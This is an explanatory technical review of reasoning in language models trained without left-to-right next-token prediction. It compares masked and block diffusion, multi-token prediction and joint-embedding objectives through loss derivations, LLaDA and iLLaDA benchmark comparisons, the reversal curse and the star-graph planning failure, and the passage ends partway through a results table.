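# Reasoning in language models trained without left-to-right next-token prediction

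## Ways to train a language model other than predicting the next word

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all well-known models learn by next-token prediction, in which the network predicts each token from all the tokens before it. These models, called autoregressive models, also generate text one token at a time, from left to right.

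Encoder models such as BERT, which Google published in 2018, read a whole text and fill in a few gaps. Masked diffusion models also fill in gaps, but the gaps can cover anything from none of the text to all of it, so these models can also generate text. Multi-token prediction trains a left-to-right model to predict several tokens ahead. Joint-embedding prediction trains a network to predict an internal representation instead of words. This representation is a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text or an image.

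Almost all models known for reasoning are autoregressive. They also had the most training data, the largest networks and the most computation to spend on intermediate steps, so their success does not show what their reasoning depends on. Models trained with other objectives can help separate these possible causes, as long as it is clear what each one changes and what it keeps the same.

### The losses

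Training adjusts the parameters of a network, written $\theta$, so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts. For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens the next-token loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The loss is high where the model gave little probability to the actual next token. The product of these probabilities over all tokens is the probability of the whole text (the chain rule of probability), so the loss is exactly the negative log-likelihood of the text.

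An encoder model hides a small random set of positions $M$ behind a special mask token and predicts the hidden tokens from everything that remains visible, on both sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}} = -\mathbb{E}_{M} \sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}}).$$

BERT hides 15% of the tokens, and *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 15 to 25% for such encoder models. Because the rate stays low throughout training, an encoder model never trains on a fully masked text, and its loss is not the likelihood of a text.

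Diffusion models come from image generation, where a network learns to remove noise from a picture a little at a time. In masked diffusion the noise is the mask token. For each training text the procedure draws a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, hides each token independently with probability $t$, and computes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,M}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \in M} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})\right].$$

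So the model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones, as BERT does, but at every masking rate. At rate $t$ the sum has about $tL$ terms, so the factor $1/t$ gives a text with one token in ten hidden the same total weight as a text with nine in ten hidden.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who introduced the diffusion model LLaDA in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, stress that training with a random masking rate instead of a fixed one lets a model generate text rather than only fill gaps, because the loss becomes an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. Such a likelihood bound, also called the ELBO (evidence lower bound), is used when the exact value takes too much computation. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, drop the factor $1/t$ from the loss in training because the loss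 then varies less from sample to sample, and use the weighted version only to score the finished model.

Diffusion language models can be trained with kinds of noise other than masking. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) survey a range of them in *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models*. The main rival to masking is uniform-state diffusion, which replaces tokens with random other tokens. A masked diffusion model fills only masks, so it leaves a token alone once it has written it, whereas a uniform-state model has no marker for finished tokens and can revise any position. Because the two have different likelihood bounds, *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns against ranking diffusion families by perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

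Block diffusion cuts the text into blocks and applies the diffusion loss inside each block, with all earlier blocks visible and unmasked:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \sum_{b} \mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}\big(x^{(b)} \mid x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(b-1)}\big).$$

The model fills in one block at a time, using all the text before it. Changing the block length moves the method between ordinary masked diffusion, where the whole text is one block, and next-token prediction, where each block is one token. With one-token blocks, the model predicts each token from the complete text before it, and the factor $1/t$ cancels the probability $t$ of hiding that token, so the loss is exactly the next-token loss.

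Multi-token prediction asks for the next $k$ tokens from each position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = -\sum_{i} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_\theta^{(j)}(x_{i+j} \mid h_i), \qquad h_i = f_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_i).$$

Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, describe the usual design for predicting several tokens at once. A shared network, the trunk $f_\theta$, turns the text so far into an internal state $h_i$, and each of $k$ output heads predicts one of the next $k$ tokens from that state. The heads do not condition on each other's choices. If a sentence can continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", each head can assign reasonable probabilities to its own word, but multiplying them still gives "New Angeles" some probability. Masked diffusion has the same weakness whenever it fills in several positions in one step.

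Joint-embedding prediction has no term for the probability of a word at all. In its general form it takes two pieces of data that belong together, $x$ and $y$, say a description of a program and the program itself, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = d\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)),\; f_\theta(y)\big),$$

where the encoder $f_\theta$ turns data into a representation, the predictor $g_\theta$ guesses the representation of $y$ from that of $x$, and $d$ is a distance. An encoder that turned everything into the same list of numbers would bring this loss to zero and be useless, so these models need some safeguard against that. They also need something else in order to write, because a predicted representation is not yet a text. Wyatt and colleagues list two examples, I-JEPA for images and LLM-JEPA for language.

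### Four meanings of "autoregressive"

When someone calls a model autoregressive, the word usually covers four separate facts about it.

Training methods can differ in their loss and in their order of factorisation, which is the order in which the loss breaks the probability of a text into steps. Left to right is the familiar choice, but the chain rule holds for any order. For example, the probability of a four-token text equals the probability of the last token, times the probability of the second token given the last, and so on. A perfect model would compute the same probability in every order, but real networks do not, because some steps are much harder to learn than others.

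Models also differ in their attention pattern. Attention is the part of a Transformer, the standard network design, that lets one position draw on others. With causal attention, each position can use only itself and earlier positions, while with bidirectional attention it can use the whole input. Finally, models differ in decoding order, which is the order in which they fill in positions when they write. It does not have to match the order used in training.

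| Family | Training loss | Order of factorisation | Attention | Decoding order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | next token | left to right | causal | left to right |
| Multi-token prediction | **next $k$ tokens** | left to right | causal | left to right |
| Encoder | **a small share of hidden tokens** | **none** | **bidirectional** | **does not normally write** |
| Masked diffusion | **a random share of hidden tokens** | **all orders equally** | **usually bidirectional** | **free, usually by confidence** |
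| Block diffusion | **masked diffusion in each block** | **left to right over blocks, all orders inside** | **causal between blocks, bidirectional inside** | **left to right over blocks, free inside** |
| Joint-embedding | **distance between representations** | **none of its own** | depends on the network | **needs another component to write** |

Bold marks a departure from the autoregressive model. Multi-token prediction differs from it in only one column. Some of these models use the extra heads to generate text faster, but they all still generate it from left to right, so their success is not evidence against left-to-right generation. Block diffusion is an important hybrid because Wang and colleagues report that nearly all large diffusion language models now work in blocks, commonly of 4 to 32 tokens. A model that writes a text of two thousand tokens in blocks of four is still left-to-right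 in almost every respect.

Of the properties in the table, attention causes the most trouble in comparisons. Standard autoregressive and masked diffusion models differ in both loss and attention, and Xue and colleagues argue that most comparisons between them fail to separate the effects of the two. Attention alone has large effects. A causal network trains on a prediction for almost every token it processes, while bidirectional masked diffusion does so for half of them on average. For a fixed token order, a causal network can compute the probability of a whole text in one pass, whereas a bidirectional network needs one pass per token. A causal network can also store and reuse earlier computations when generating text. Plain bidirectional attention does not allow this, because each new token changes the computation at every position.

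The training loss does not determine whether a model's attention is causal or bidirectional. To separate the two choices, Xue and colleagues built AO-GPT, a causal GPT-style network that learns to predict tokens in any order and receives the position of the token to predict as an extra input. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) also combines masked diffusion with causal attention, which makes it possible to compute an exact likelihood. *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the output of a causal any-order model still depends on the order in which it has placed the tokens so far, while the output of a bidirectional model depends only on which tokens are there.

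### Masked diffusion as prediction in every order

The table lists the factorisation of masked diffusion as "all orders equally". This is a theorem, and it changes how one should compare masked diffusion with next-token prediction.

Imagine an any-order autoregressive model. For each training text it draws an order $\sigma$ at random from all $L!$ possible orders and predicts the tokens one by one in that order. Its loss is

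$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{any}} = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_{\sigma_i} \mid x_{\sigma_1}, \dots, x_{\sigma_{i-1}})\right].$$

Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, proved that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{any}}$ are equal. A short count shows why. Both losses consist of terms of the same form: predict one particular hidden token while $k$ tokens, including that one, are hidden and the other $L-k$ are visible. In the diffusion loss, the weight of such a term is the probability of drawing that mask pattern at rate $t$, divided by $t$ and averaged over all rates:

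$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\, t^{k} (1-t)^{L-k}\, dt = \frac{(k-1)!\,(L-k)!}{L!}.$$

In the any-order loss, the term appears in every order that places the $L-k$ visible tokens first, then the token being predicted, then the remaining $k-1$ tokens. Of the $L!$ possible orders, $(L-k)!\,(k-1)!$ do this, which is the same fraction.

The result is older than the current diffusion models. *Probabilistically Masked Language Model Capable of Autoregressive Generation in Arbitrary Word Order* (2020) proved it for a BERT-like model with a uniformly drawn masking rate, using the same count of orders. *Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2021) derived it for diffusion models by letting the number of diffusion steps go to infinity. Randomising the masking rate in an encoder's loss and weighting the loss by $1/t$ therefore gives the loss of an autoregressive model that has no fixed direction.

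It also explains where the bound comes from. The any-order model gives a text the average of its probabilities under all orders. The loss averages the logarithms of those probabilities, and an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The two are equal only if the model gives the text the same probability in every order.

The distribution over orders can also be non-uniform. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025), each position has its own masking schedule, so some positions tend to stay visible longer than others and the loss averages over orders with unequal weights. *Set Diffusion* (2026) extends the relation to any distribution over orders, from uniform to strict left-to-right.

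Next-token prediction is therefore among the tasks that a masked diffusion model trains on. A text of four tokens has $2^4 = 16$ mask patterns, and four of them hide exactly the end of the text: the last token, the last two, the last three, or all four. These are the situations in which an autoregressive model finds itself. With $t$ uniform, a given pattern that hides $k$ of $L$ tokens comes up with probability

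$$\int_0^1 t^k (1-t)^{L-k}\, dt = \frac{1}{(L+1)\binom{L}{k}},$$

which gives $1/20$, $1/30$, $1/20$ and $1/5$ for the four patterns. They add up to one third. At ten tokens only 10 of 1,024 patterns hide exactly the end, and their share is about 12%, most of which (9 points) is the completely hidden text. At a thousand tokens it is about a tenth of a percent.

Even these figures overstate the share of next-token prediction. When the last three tokens are hidden, the diffusion loss scores the predictions for all three, but only the prediction for the first is a next-token prediction. Weighted as in the loss, next-token predictions make up one sixth of the total for a four-token sequence and about 2.3% for a ten-token sequence.

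*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between flexible writing order and harder training. A masked diffusion model can write in any order, but for texts of length $L$ it has to learn exponentially many prediction tasks, while an autoregressive model learns only $L$. Some of the additional tasks are harder than any of the left-to-right ones. The paper's extreme example is a text that contains a random string followed by its cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to compute from the string but practically impossible to reverse. A model that sees only the hash therefore has no efficient way to predict the string. Ordinary text can also be easier to predict in one direction than in another, but the difference is much smaller.

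The theorem applies only to the training loss, not to how the model generates text. Wang and colleagues point out that the likelihood bound averages over uniformly random orders, while diffusion models in use choose their order by confidence, so the bound doesn't measure them under the order they actually use. The exact likelihood under the confidence order can be computed, but only by revealing the tokens one at a time. Using it changes the compute multiple, the factor by which a diffusion model needs more training compute than an autoregressive model to reach the same loss.

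### How a masked diffusion model writes

Nie and colleagues illustrate LLaDA with a question similar to this one: if a runner goes 12 kilometres an hour for four hours and then 6 kilometres an hour for four more, how far does she run? An autoregressive model would write the first number, then the multiplication sign, and so on to the total, with one pass through the network per token.

A masked diffusion model starts from the question followed by an answer that consists entirely of masks. The user fixes the length of the answer and the number of steps beforehand. Suppose fifteen tokens and five steps. In each step the network predicts all masked positions at once, and for each position it produces a best guess and a probability for that guess. In the original procedure it keeps a random selection of the guesses and masks the rest again. Under confidence-based decoding it keeps those with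 the highest probability. Here the first step produces fifteen guesses, keeps three and discards twelve; the second makes twelve new guesses with those three in view, and keeps three more. An idealised run might go like this:

| After step | Distance in first part | Distance in second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | □ □ □ = □ | □ □ □ = □ | □ □ □ = □ |
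| 2 | 12 × 4 = □ | □ □ □ = □ | □ □ □ = □ |
| 3 | 12 × 4 = □ | 6 × 4 = □ | □ □ □ = □ |
| 4 | 12 × 4 = 48 | 6 × 4 = 24 | □ + □ = □ |
| 5 | 12 × 4 = 48 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 48 + 24 = 72 |

The equals signs come early because the model can predict the layout of the answer before any number. The factors only need to be copied from the question. Both products appear in the same step, which is fine because neither depends on the other. The total depends on both products, and it comes last, after both are filled in.

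The procedure does not guarantee such a convenient order. The model could assign high probability to a wrong total in step 2 and keep it. Since a masked diffusion model does not revise tokens it has kept, it would then have to generate the rest of the answer with the mistake in place. With only one step, the network would have to produce all fifteen tokens from the question alone, including the 72, without having already generated the 48 and the 24. With fifteen steps, it would generate one token at a time, using as many passes as the autoregressive model, but not necessarily from left to right.

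In practice, the order is often more restricted. Some models, including the version of LLaDA tuned for conversation, divide the answer into blocks and finish each one before starting the next, although LLaDA's training did not use blocks.

### Reasoning and the tests for it

Reasoning here means reaching answers that need several steps, where later steps use the results of earlier ones. The runner's total is a simple example, but recalling a country's capital doesn't count, even if the country is obscure. A model may write out the steps before its answer, which is called a chain of thought, or carry them out inside the network and output only the result. Both count as reasoning.

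Five tests come up again and again in the research on these models:

- GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school word problems of the runner's kind, each of which takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH contains 12,500 problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions, in subjects from algebra to number theory, and calls for some insight as well as calculation.
- BBH, short for BIG-Bench Hard, brings together 23 varied tasks that earlier language models did worse at than the average person, such as following objects through a series of swaps or working out an order from clues.
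- Countdown, named after the television game, gives a few numbers and a target, and the solver has to combine the numbers with the four arithmetic operations so as to hit the target.
- Sudoku is the familiar puzzle in which every row, column and box of a grid must contain each digit once.

GSM8K, MATH and BBH test general language models, whose broad training data may include similar problems that raise their scores. The leading autoregressive models now score close to the maximum on GSM8K and MATH, but both remain useful for the much smaller models used in most work on other training objectives. Researchers often train small models on Countdown or Sudoku alone, which lets them control the training data. Decoding order also matters in both puzzles. For example, the easiest Sudoku cell to fill in is seldom the one at the top left.

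Scores on any of these tests depend on the decoding method as well as the training. Nie and colleagues found that the untuned version of LLaDA solved 52.3% of GSM8K problems when it filled in its answers in random order, and 64.7% when the same weights were used but the positions with the most confident predictions were filled in first.

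## The view that data and scale matter and the objective does not

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA to test a claim about where the abilities of language models come from. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A language model gets its abilities from fitting the distribution of text by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the parameters until real text is as probable as possible under the model.
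2. Next-token prediction is one way to do this.
3. Any other training method that would also recover the true distribution should produce the same abilities, given a Transformer with enough parameters and enough data.

Masked diffusion is such a method, so it should also improve steadily with scale, learn in context (pick up a task from examples in the prompt) and follow instructions. They do not list reasoning among these abilities, but they test it with GSM8K and MATH, and the argument would apply to it equally. For support they point to image generation, where diffusion models built on Transformers also improve with scale.

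The argument that the objective does not matter covers only objectives that fit a likelihood, so it excludes encoder models such as BERT and joint-embedding prediction.

### What consistency guarantees

The third step relies on a property that statisticians call Fisher consistency. A training method has it if unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect optimisation would lead it to the true distribution. Averaged over all text, the next-token loss splits into two parts:

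$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] = H(p_{\text{data}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The entropy $H$ is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and is zero only when they match. The masked diffusion loss has a third part, the gap between the likelihood bound and the exact value. A network that predicted every hidden token with its true probability would make both the divergence and the gap zero, so both losses have the same minimum and reach it at the same distribution. Two models at that minimum, writing one token at a time, would answer every question with the same probabilities, so no reasoning test could distinguish them.

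Real models stop far short of that point, and consistency does not determine how fast they approach it. For example, the mean and the median of a sample are both consistent estimates of the centre of a bell curve, but the median needs about 57% more observations for the same precision.

A language model's loss averages over all tokens, but reasoning often depends on a few of them. In a worked answer to a word problem, most tokens are easy to predict and only a handful contain the calculation. Two models can therefore have the same loss even though one is slightly better at predicting the phrasing and the other is better at predicting the numbers.

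Nie and colleagues discuss an earlier study, which several of them worked on, that suggested masked diffusion needs 16 times as much training compute as next-token prediction to reach the same likelihood. They reply that likelihood is a rather indirect measure of task performance, and that for a diffusion model we only have a bound on it. This is a fair answer to the estimate, but it weakens their own argument. If likelihood is an indirect guide to abilities, the fact that both methods maximise it is only an indirect reason to expect the same abilities from them.

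How a model generates its answer also affects its score. Filling in the most confident positions first, several at a time, differs from sampling from the learned distribution. The version of LLaDA tuned for conversation scored 69.4% on GSM8K and 31.9% on MATH when it filled in the whole answer by confidence. It scored 78.6% and 42.2% with the same weights when it wrote block by block from left to right. Nie and colleagues trace the difference to their fine-tuning data, where they padded short answers with end-of-text tokens. The model became so confident about these tokens that it ended its answers too early. The gap of about ten points is larger than many of the differences between models reported below.

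### LLaDA 8B

The 8-billion-parameter version of LLaDA was the first large test of the argument. Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens in a single run, without tuning the training settings. They compared it with LLaMA3 8B, an autoregressive model from Meta, under the same protocol. The scores below are for the base models, before any tuning for conversation. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that tests knowledge more than reasoning.

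| | LLaDA 8B | LLaMA3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2.3 trillion | 15 trillion |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| BBH | 49.7 | 62.1 |
| GSM8K | 70.3 | 48.7 |
| MATH | 31.4 | 16.0 |

LLaDA was trained on less than a sixth as much data as Meta's model. It scored almost twice as high on MATH but 12 points lower on BBH. It is hard to see how the objective could explain both results, since both tests mainly call for multi-step reasoning. Nie and colleagues suspect that LLaDA's strengths and weaknesses come from differences in the quality and mix of the training data, but they cannot check this because Meta has not published its data. LLaDA also leads by 19 points on CMMLU, a Chinese exam, most likely because it was trained on more Chinese text. A larger share of mathematics in its training data could also have raised its GSM8K and MATH scores.

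The result also depends on which autoregressive model LLaDA is compared with. Qwen2.5 7B, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens, scores well above LLaDA, with 85.4 on GSM8K and 49.8 on MATH by Alibaba's own account.

A model may score well on GSM8K because its training data contained the test problems or close copies of them. To check this, Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA and LLaMA3 on problems from iGSM, a program that generates artificial word problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 4. An early version of their paper gives results for a hundred problems at each of three lengths. LLaDA solved 64% of the four-step problems, 41% of the five-step problems and 44% of the six-step problems, while LLaMA3 solved 38%, 35% and 34%. Guessing would give 20%. With so few problems, only LLaDA's lead at four steps is clearly more than chance variation. Still, if LLaDA had memorised GSM8K,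 one would expect it to fall behind LLaMA3 on problems it cannot have seen, and it did not.

None of this isolates the effect of the objective. Comparisons on identical data come closer. Nie and colleagues report that smaller autoregressive models trained on LLaDA's data did about as well as diffusion models trained with the same compute, but the team lacked the resources to train an autoregressive model with as much compute as LLaDA used.

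LLaDA solves 70% of GSM8K even though next-token predictions make up a tiny share of its training, so next-token prediction is not necessary for multi-step arithmetic at that level.

### iLLaDA

The successor, iLLaDA, came out in June 2026 (Nie, Min and colleagues, *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*). It kept the loss, bidirectional attention and network size almost unchanged, but was trained on 12 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. The base model's score rose from 49.7 to 71.3 on BBH, from 70.3 to 81.9 on GSM8K and from 31.4 to 38.4 on MATH. This is good evidence that data matter, because the objective stayed the same. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the amount of data, because the new corpus may also be of better quality, and the developers changed the learning-rate schedule and doubled the maximum length of the training texts.

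The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* reported that the iLLaDA base model matches the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B, based on average scores over eight tests of 63.9 for iLLaDA and 63.3 for Qwen2.5. But the iLLaDA paper lists lower Qwen2.5 scores than the original LLaDA paper does for the same model on the same tests. For example, the BBH score is 63.9 in the iLLaDA paper and 70.4 in the LLaDA paper. Neither team ran Qwen2.5. The LLaDA paper takes the scores from Qwen's own technical report, while the iLLaDA paper takes them from the developers of Dream, another diffusion model.

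| Test | iLLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B, as given in the iLLaDA paper | Qwen2.5 7B, as given in the LLaDA paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.8 | 71.9 | 74.2 |
| BBH | 71.3 | 63.9 | 70.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 60.8 | 51.5 | 63.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 76.6 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| GSM8K | 81.9 | 78.9 | 85.4 |
| MATH | 38.4 | 41.1 | 49.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.0 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
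| MBPP (programming) | 57.8 | 63.6 | 74.9 |
| Average | 63.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 |

The last average is calculated from the scores above it and does not appear in either paper. With Qwen's own figures, Qwen2.5 leads by more than five points. These figures may be generous, because developers have an interest in choosing settings that suit their model. On ARC-Challenge, for instance, Qwen's developers put 25 solved examples in the prompt, whereas LLaDA got none.

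iLLaDA's lead is not secure even with the lower figures. In the iLLaDA paper's own comparison, Qwen2.5 has the higher average on the seven tests other than ARC-Challenge, 65.0 to 64.4. For multiple-choice tests, Nie, Min and colleagues also replaced the likelihood bound with their own score. To compute it, they reveal the tokens of a candidate answer one at a time, starting with the one the model is most confident about, and add up the log-probabilities. They adopted this score because it gave better results. Its effect on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag accounts for more than half of iLLaDA's 0.6-point lead on the average of all eight tests.

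iLLaDA leads Qwen2.5 on BBH by either 7.4 points or 0.9. On GSM8K it is either 3 points ahead or 3.5 behind, and on MATH it is behind by either 2.7 points or 11.4. The two base models are probably close on BBH and GSM8K, and Qwen2.5 is better at harder mathematics. Even where they are level, iLLaDA's developers may have had better data, since Qwen2.5 dates from 2024. Nie, Min and colleagues acknowledge that they have no fully matched comparison with an autoregressive model, because they used their compute on the 12-trillion-token run.

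### After instruction tuning

The gap is much wider after instruction tuning. iLLaDA averages 67.1 over seven tests, while Qwen2.5 7B averages 77.1. The two are close on GSM8K (89.0 and 91.6), but iLLaDA scores much lower on MATH (56.7 and 75.5) and HumanEval (65.9 and 84.8).

Nie, Min and colleagues attribute most of this gap to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Qwen2.5 had this training after fine-tuning, and iLLaDA did not. The explanation is plausible, since the base models' scores are much closer, but nobody has tested it here. A test would need either an iLLaDA trained with reinforcement learning or scores for Qwen2.5 from before that stage. Qwen2.5 may also have had better fine-tuning data.

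If the explanation is right, a good part of a modern model's reasoning comes from reinforcement learning rather than maximum likelihood. This is a problem for the first step of the argument, because reinforcement learning does not fit the distribution of existing text.

Reinforcement learning would not by itself favour next-token prediction, because methods also exist for masked diffusion models, and Nie, Min and colleagues expect them to work on iLLaDA. But the usual methods need the probability that the model gave to its own answer, which a bidirectional diffusion model normally has to estimate. The objective could therefore affect reasoning indirectly, by making reinforcement learning easier or harder.

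On some difficult problems, the tuned iLLaDA repeats phrases such as "Wait, let me check again" and never reaches a final answer. Its developers blame the part of the fine-tuning data made up of chains of thought written by other reasoning models. To fix this, they gradually raise the probability of a token that ends the thinking phase as the text gets longer. Their explanation is not specific to diffusion, but it does mean that iLLaDA learned some of its reasoning style from other models, almost certainly autoregressive ones, even though its network was trained from scratch.

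### The reversal curse

Nie and colleagues allow one exception to their view. They attribute the reversal curse, a known weakness of autoregressive models, directly to left-to-right training. A model that has learned "Alice's child is Bob" often cannot name Bob's parent. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the curse more generally as handling statements of the form $aRb$ but having trouble with $bR^{-1}a$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse relation, such as "parent of" for "child of".

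The reversal curse affects facts stored in the weights. Strong models can often work out the reverse when the original sentence is in the prompt. The curse is therefore closer to a failure of memory than of multi-step reasoning, but it is a clear case in which models learn different things from the same text.

To test LLaDA, Nie and colleagues collected 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave each model one line and asked for the next or previous line, with no additional training.

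| | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 51.8% | 45.6% |

When asked, for example, which line comes before "but voices can be heard", LLaDA correctly gave the line about the empty mountain where no one is in sight, while GPT-4o gave a line from a different poem. LLaDA's score drops 6 points when the task is to give the previous line instead of the next, and GPT-4o's drops 48. But much of that difference arises because LLaDA gets far fewer next lines right. On previous lines, it scores 11 points higher than GPT-4o and 8 higher than Qwen2.5.

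Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned several models on facts stated in only one direction, then asked about them in the other. On facts from the T-REx collection, LLaDA answered 92.3% of the questions in the trained direction and 81.5% in reverse. LLaMA3.1 8B fell from 87.3% to 2.8%, and Qwen2.5 7B from 89.8% to 2.3%. Qwen3.5 4B, a more recent model built for reasoning, fell from 100% to zero. Before this experiment, Qwen2.5 had been trained on about eight times as much text as LLaDA, so more ordinary data does not prevent this failure on newly learned facts.

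The usual explanation is that an autoregressive model trained on "A is B" learns to predict B from A but never A from B, whereas masking sometimes hides A and leaves B visible. Jeon and colleagues argue that this is incomplete. A masked model learns to recover A in "□ is B", where B is to the right of the blank. The reverse question has the form "B is □", with B on the left, and the loss does not require what the model learned in one order to transfer to the other.

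They analysed the transfer in a model with a single attention layer. There, a visible token B at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{ij}\, Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of A as the guess for position $i$. The number $Y_{A,B}$ is the stored association from B to A, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$. In most current models, word positions influence the attention but not the stored association. Training on "□ is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, and "B is □" can then draw on the same number, provided the gap pays enough attention to B. Next-token training on "A is B" changes only associations that start from the tokens before B. It never touches $Y_{A,B}$.

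Jeon and colleagues tested this on artificial sequences of ten tokens, each containing one pair of letters that always appeared in the same order. A one-layer autoregressive model got none of the reversed questions right, while a one-layer masked diffusion model got 43%. They then changed only how the diffusion model represents positions. Reverse accuracy dropped to 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the stored content, and rose to 99.8% with one that adds a distance penalty to the attention. All three diffusion models had the same objective and had learned the forward direction almost perfectly. The objective makes the transfer possible, but how much occurs depends on the network's design.

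Autoregressive models can also learn facts in both directions if the training data include reversed text. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes a method that splits each text into chunks, such as words or names, and reverses the order of the chunks but not the words within them. The model then trains on both the original and the reversed text. On invented facts, accuracy in the reverse direction rose from 0% to between 70 and 100%. Adding reversed text during pretraining did not harm ordinary forward prediction, and it improved results when training was limited by data rather than compute.

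This is weaker evidence than it first appears for the view that data matter and the objective does not. The model still predicts the next token, but the reversed copies add no new facts. They make the model predict earlier parts of a text from later ones, so it learns two orders of factorisation instead of one. In terms of the losses, this is a step from next-token prediction towards masked diffusion, which trains on every order.

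## The view that next-token training teaches shortcuts, and multi-token prediction as the remedy

In many problems, the first step of the answer depends on how the answer ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that next-token training can fail to teach that first step, even when the network could do the computation and has plenty of examples.

The usual defence of next-token prediction is that, by the chain rule, a left-to-right model can represent any distribution over texts, including texts that contain good plans. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this. But training may never find the right parameters, even if they exist, and the consistency argument for LLaDA doesn't show that training will find them either.

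### The star graph

To show the failure they use a very simple planning problem. A star graph has a start node with several arms, and the goal is the last node of one arm. The model receives a shuffled list of edges, then the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Take this graph with two arms:

2→8, 1→6, 5→9, 8→4, 5→2, 9→1; start 5, goal 6.

It is easiest to solve backwards. Only one edge leads to 6, and it comes from 1. The only edge to 1 comes from 9, and the only edge to 9 comes from 5, so the path is 5, 9, 1, 6. Solving it forwards is harder because two edges leave 5, and neither shows by itself which arm ends at 6.

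During training, an autoregressive model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, not from tokens it wrote itself (a procedure called teacher forcing). For this graph, that gives it three predictions to learn:

| Token to predict | Path so far | Easiest way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | trace the path back from 6 |
| 1 | 5, 9 | find the edge that starts at 9 |
| 6 | 5, 9, 1 | find the edge that starts at 1, or copy the goal |

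Two of the three tokens need only a lookup, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The model learns the lookup quickly. From then on, these tokens add almost nothing to the loss, so the model no longer learns anything from them about the path as a whole.

That leaves the 9 as the only useful training signal. To predict it, the network has to chain several lookups, and a mistake in any of them leads to an arbitrary node. A procedure with most of its steps right therefore scores no better than one with all of them wrong, so training cannot improve the procedure gradually. If the network could use any of $|C|$ operations at each of $l$ steps, there are $|C|^l$ possible combinations, or 100,000 for ten operations and five steps. More training data does not help, because the lookup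 shortcut works on every new example too.

This estimate assumes that training must find the operation for each step separately. But tracing a path repeats the same operation, and Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that a network already biased toward reusing operations would need to search only $|C|$ options.

In the experiments, the networks did not find the solution. They trained on 200,000 graphs of one shape and were tested on new graphs of the same shape with different labels. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model already trained on ordinary text, and for a small GPT trained from scratch. Arm lengths include the start node.

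| | 2 arms of 5 | 2 arms of 20 | 5 arms of 5 | 10 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an arm | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-2 Large, standard training | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 Large, path written backwards | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 Large, earlier steps hidden | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Small GPT, standard training | 49.8 | 49.1 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
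| Small GPT, path written backwards | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
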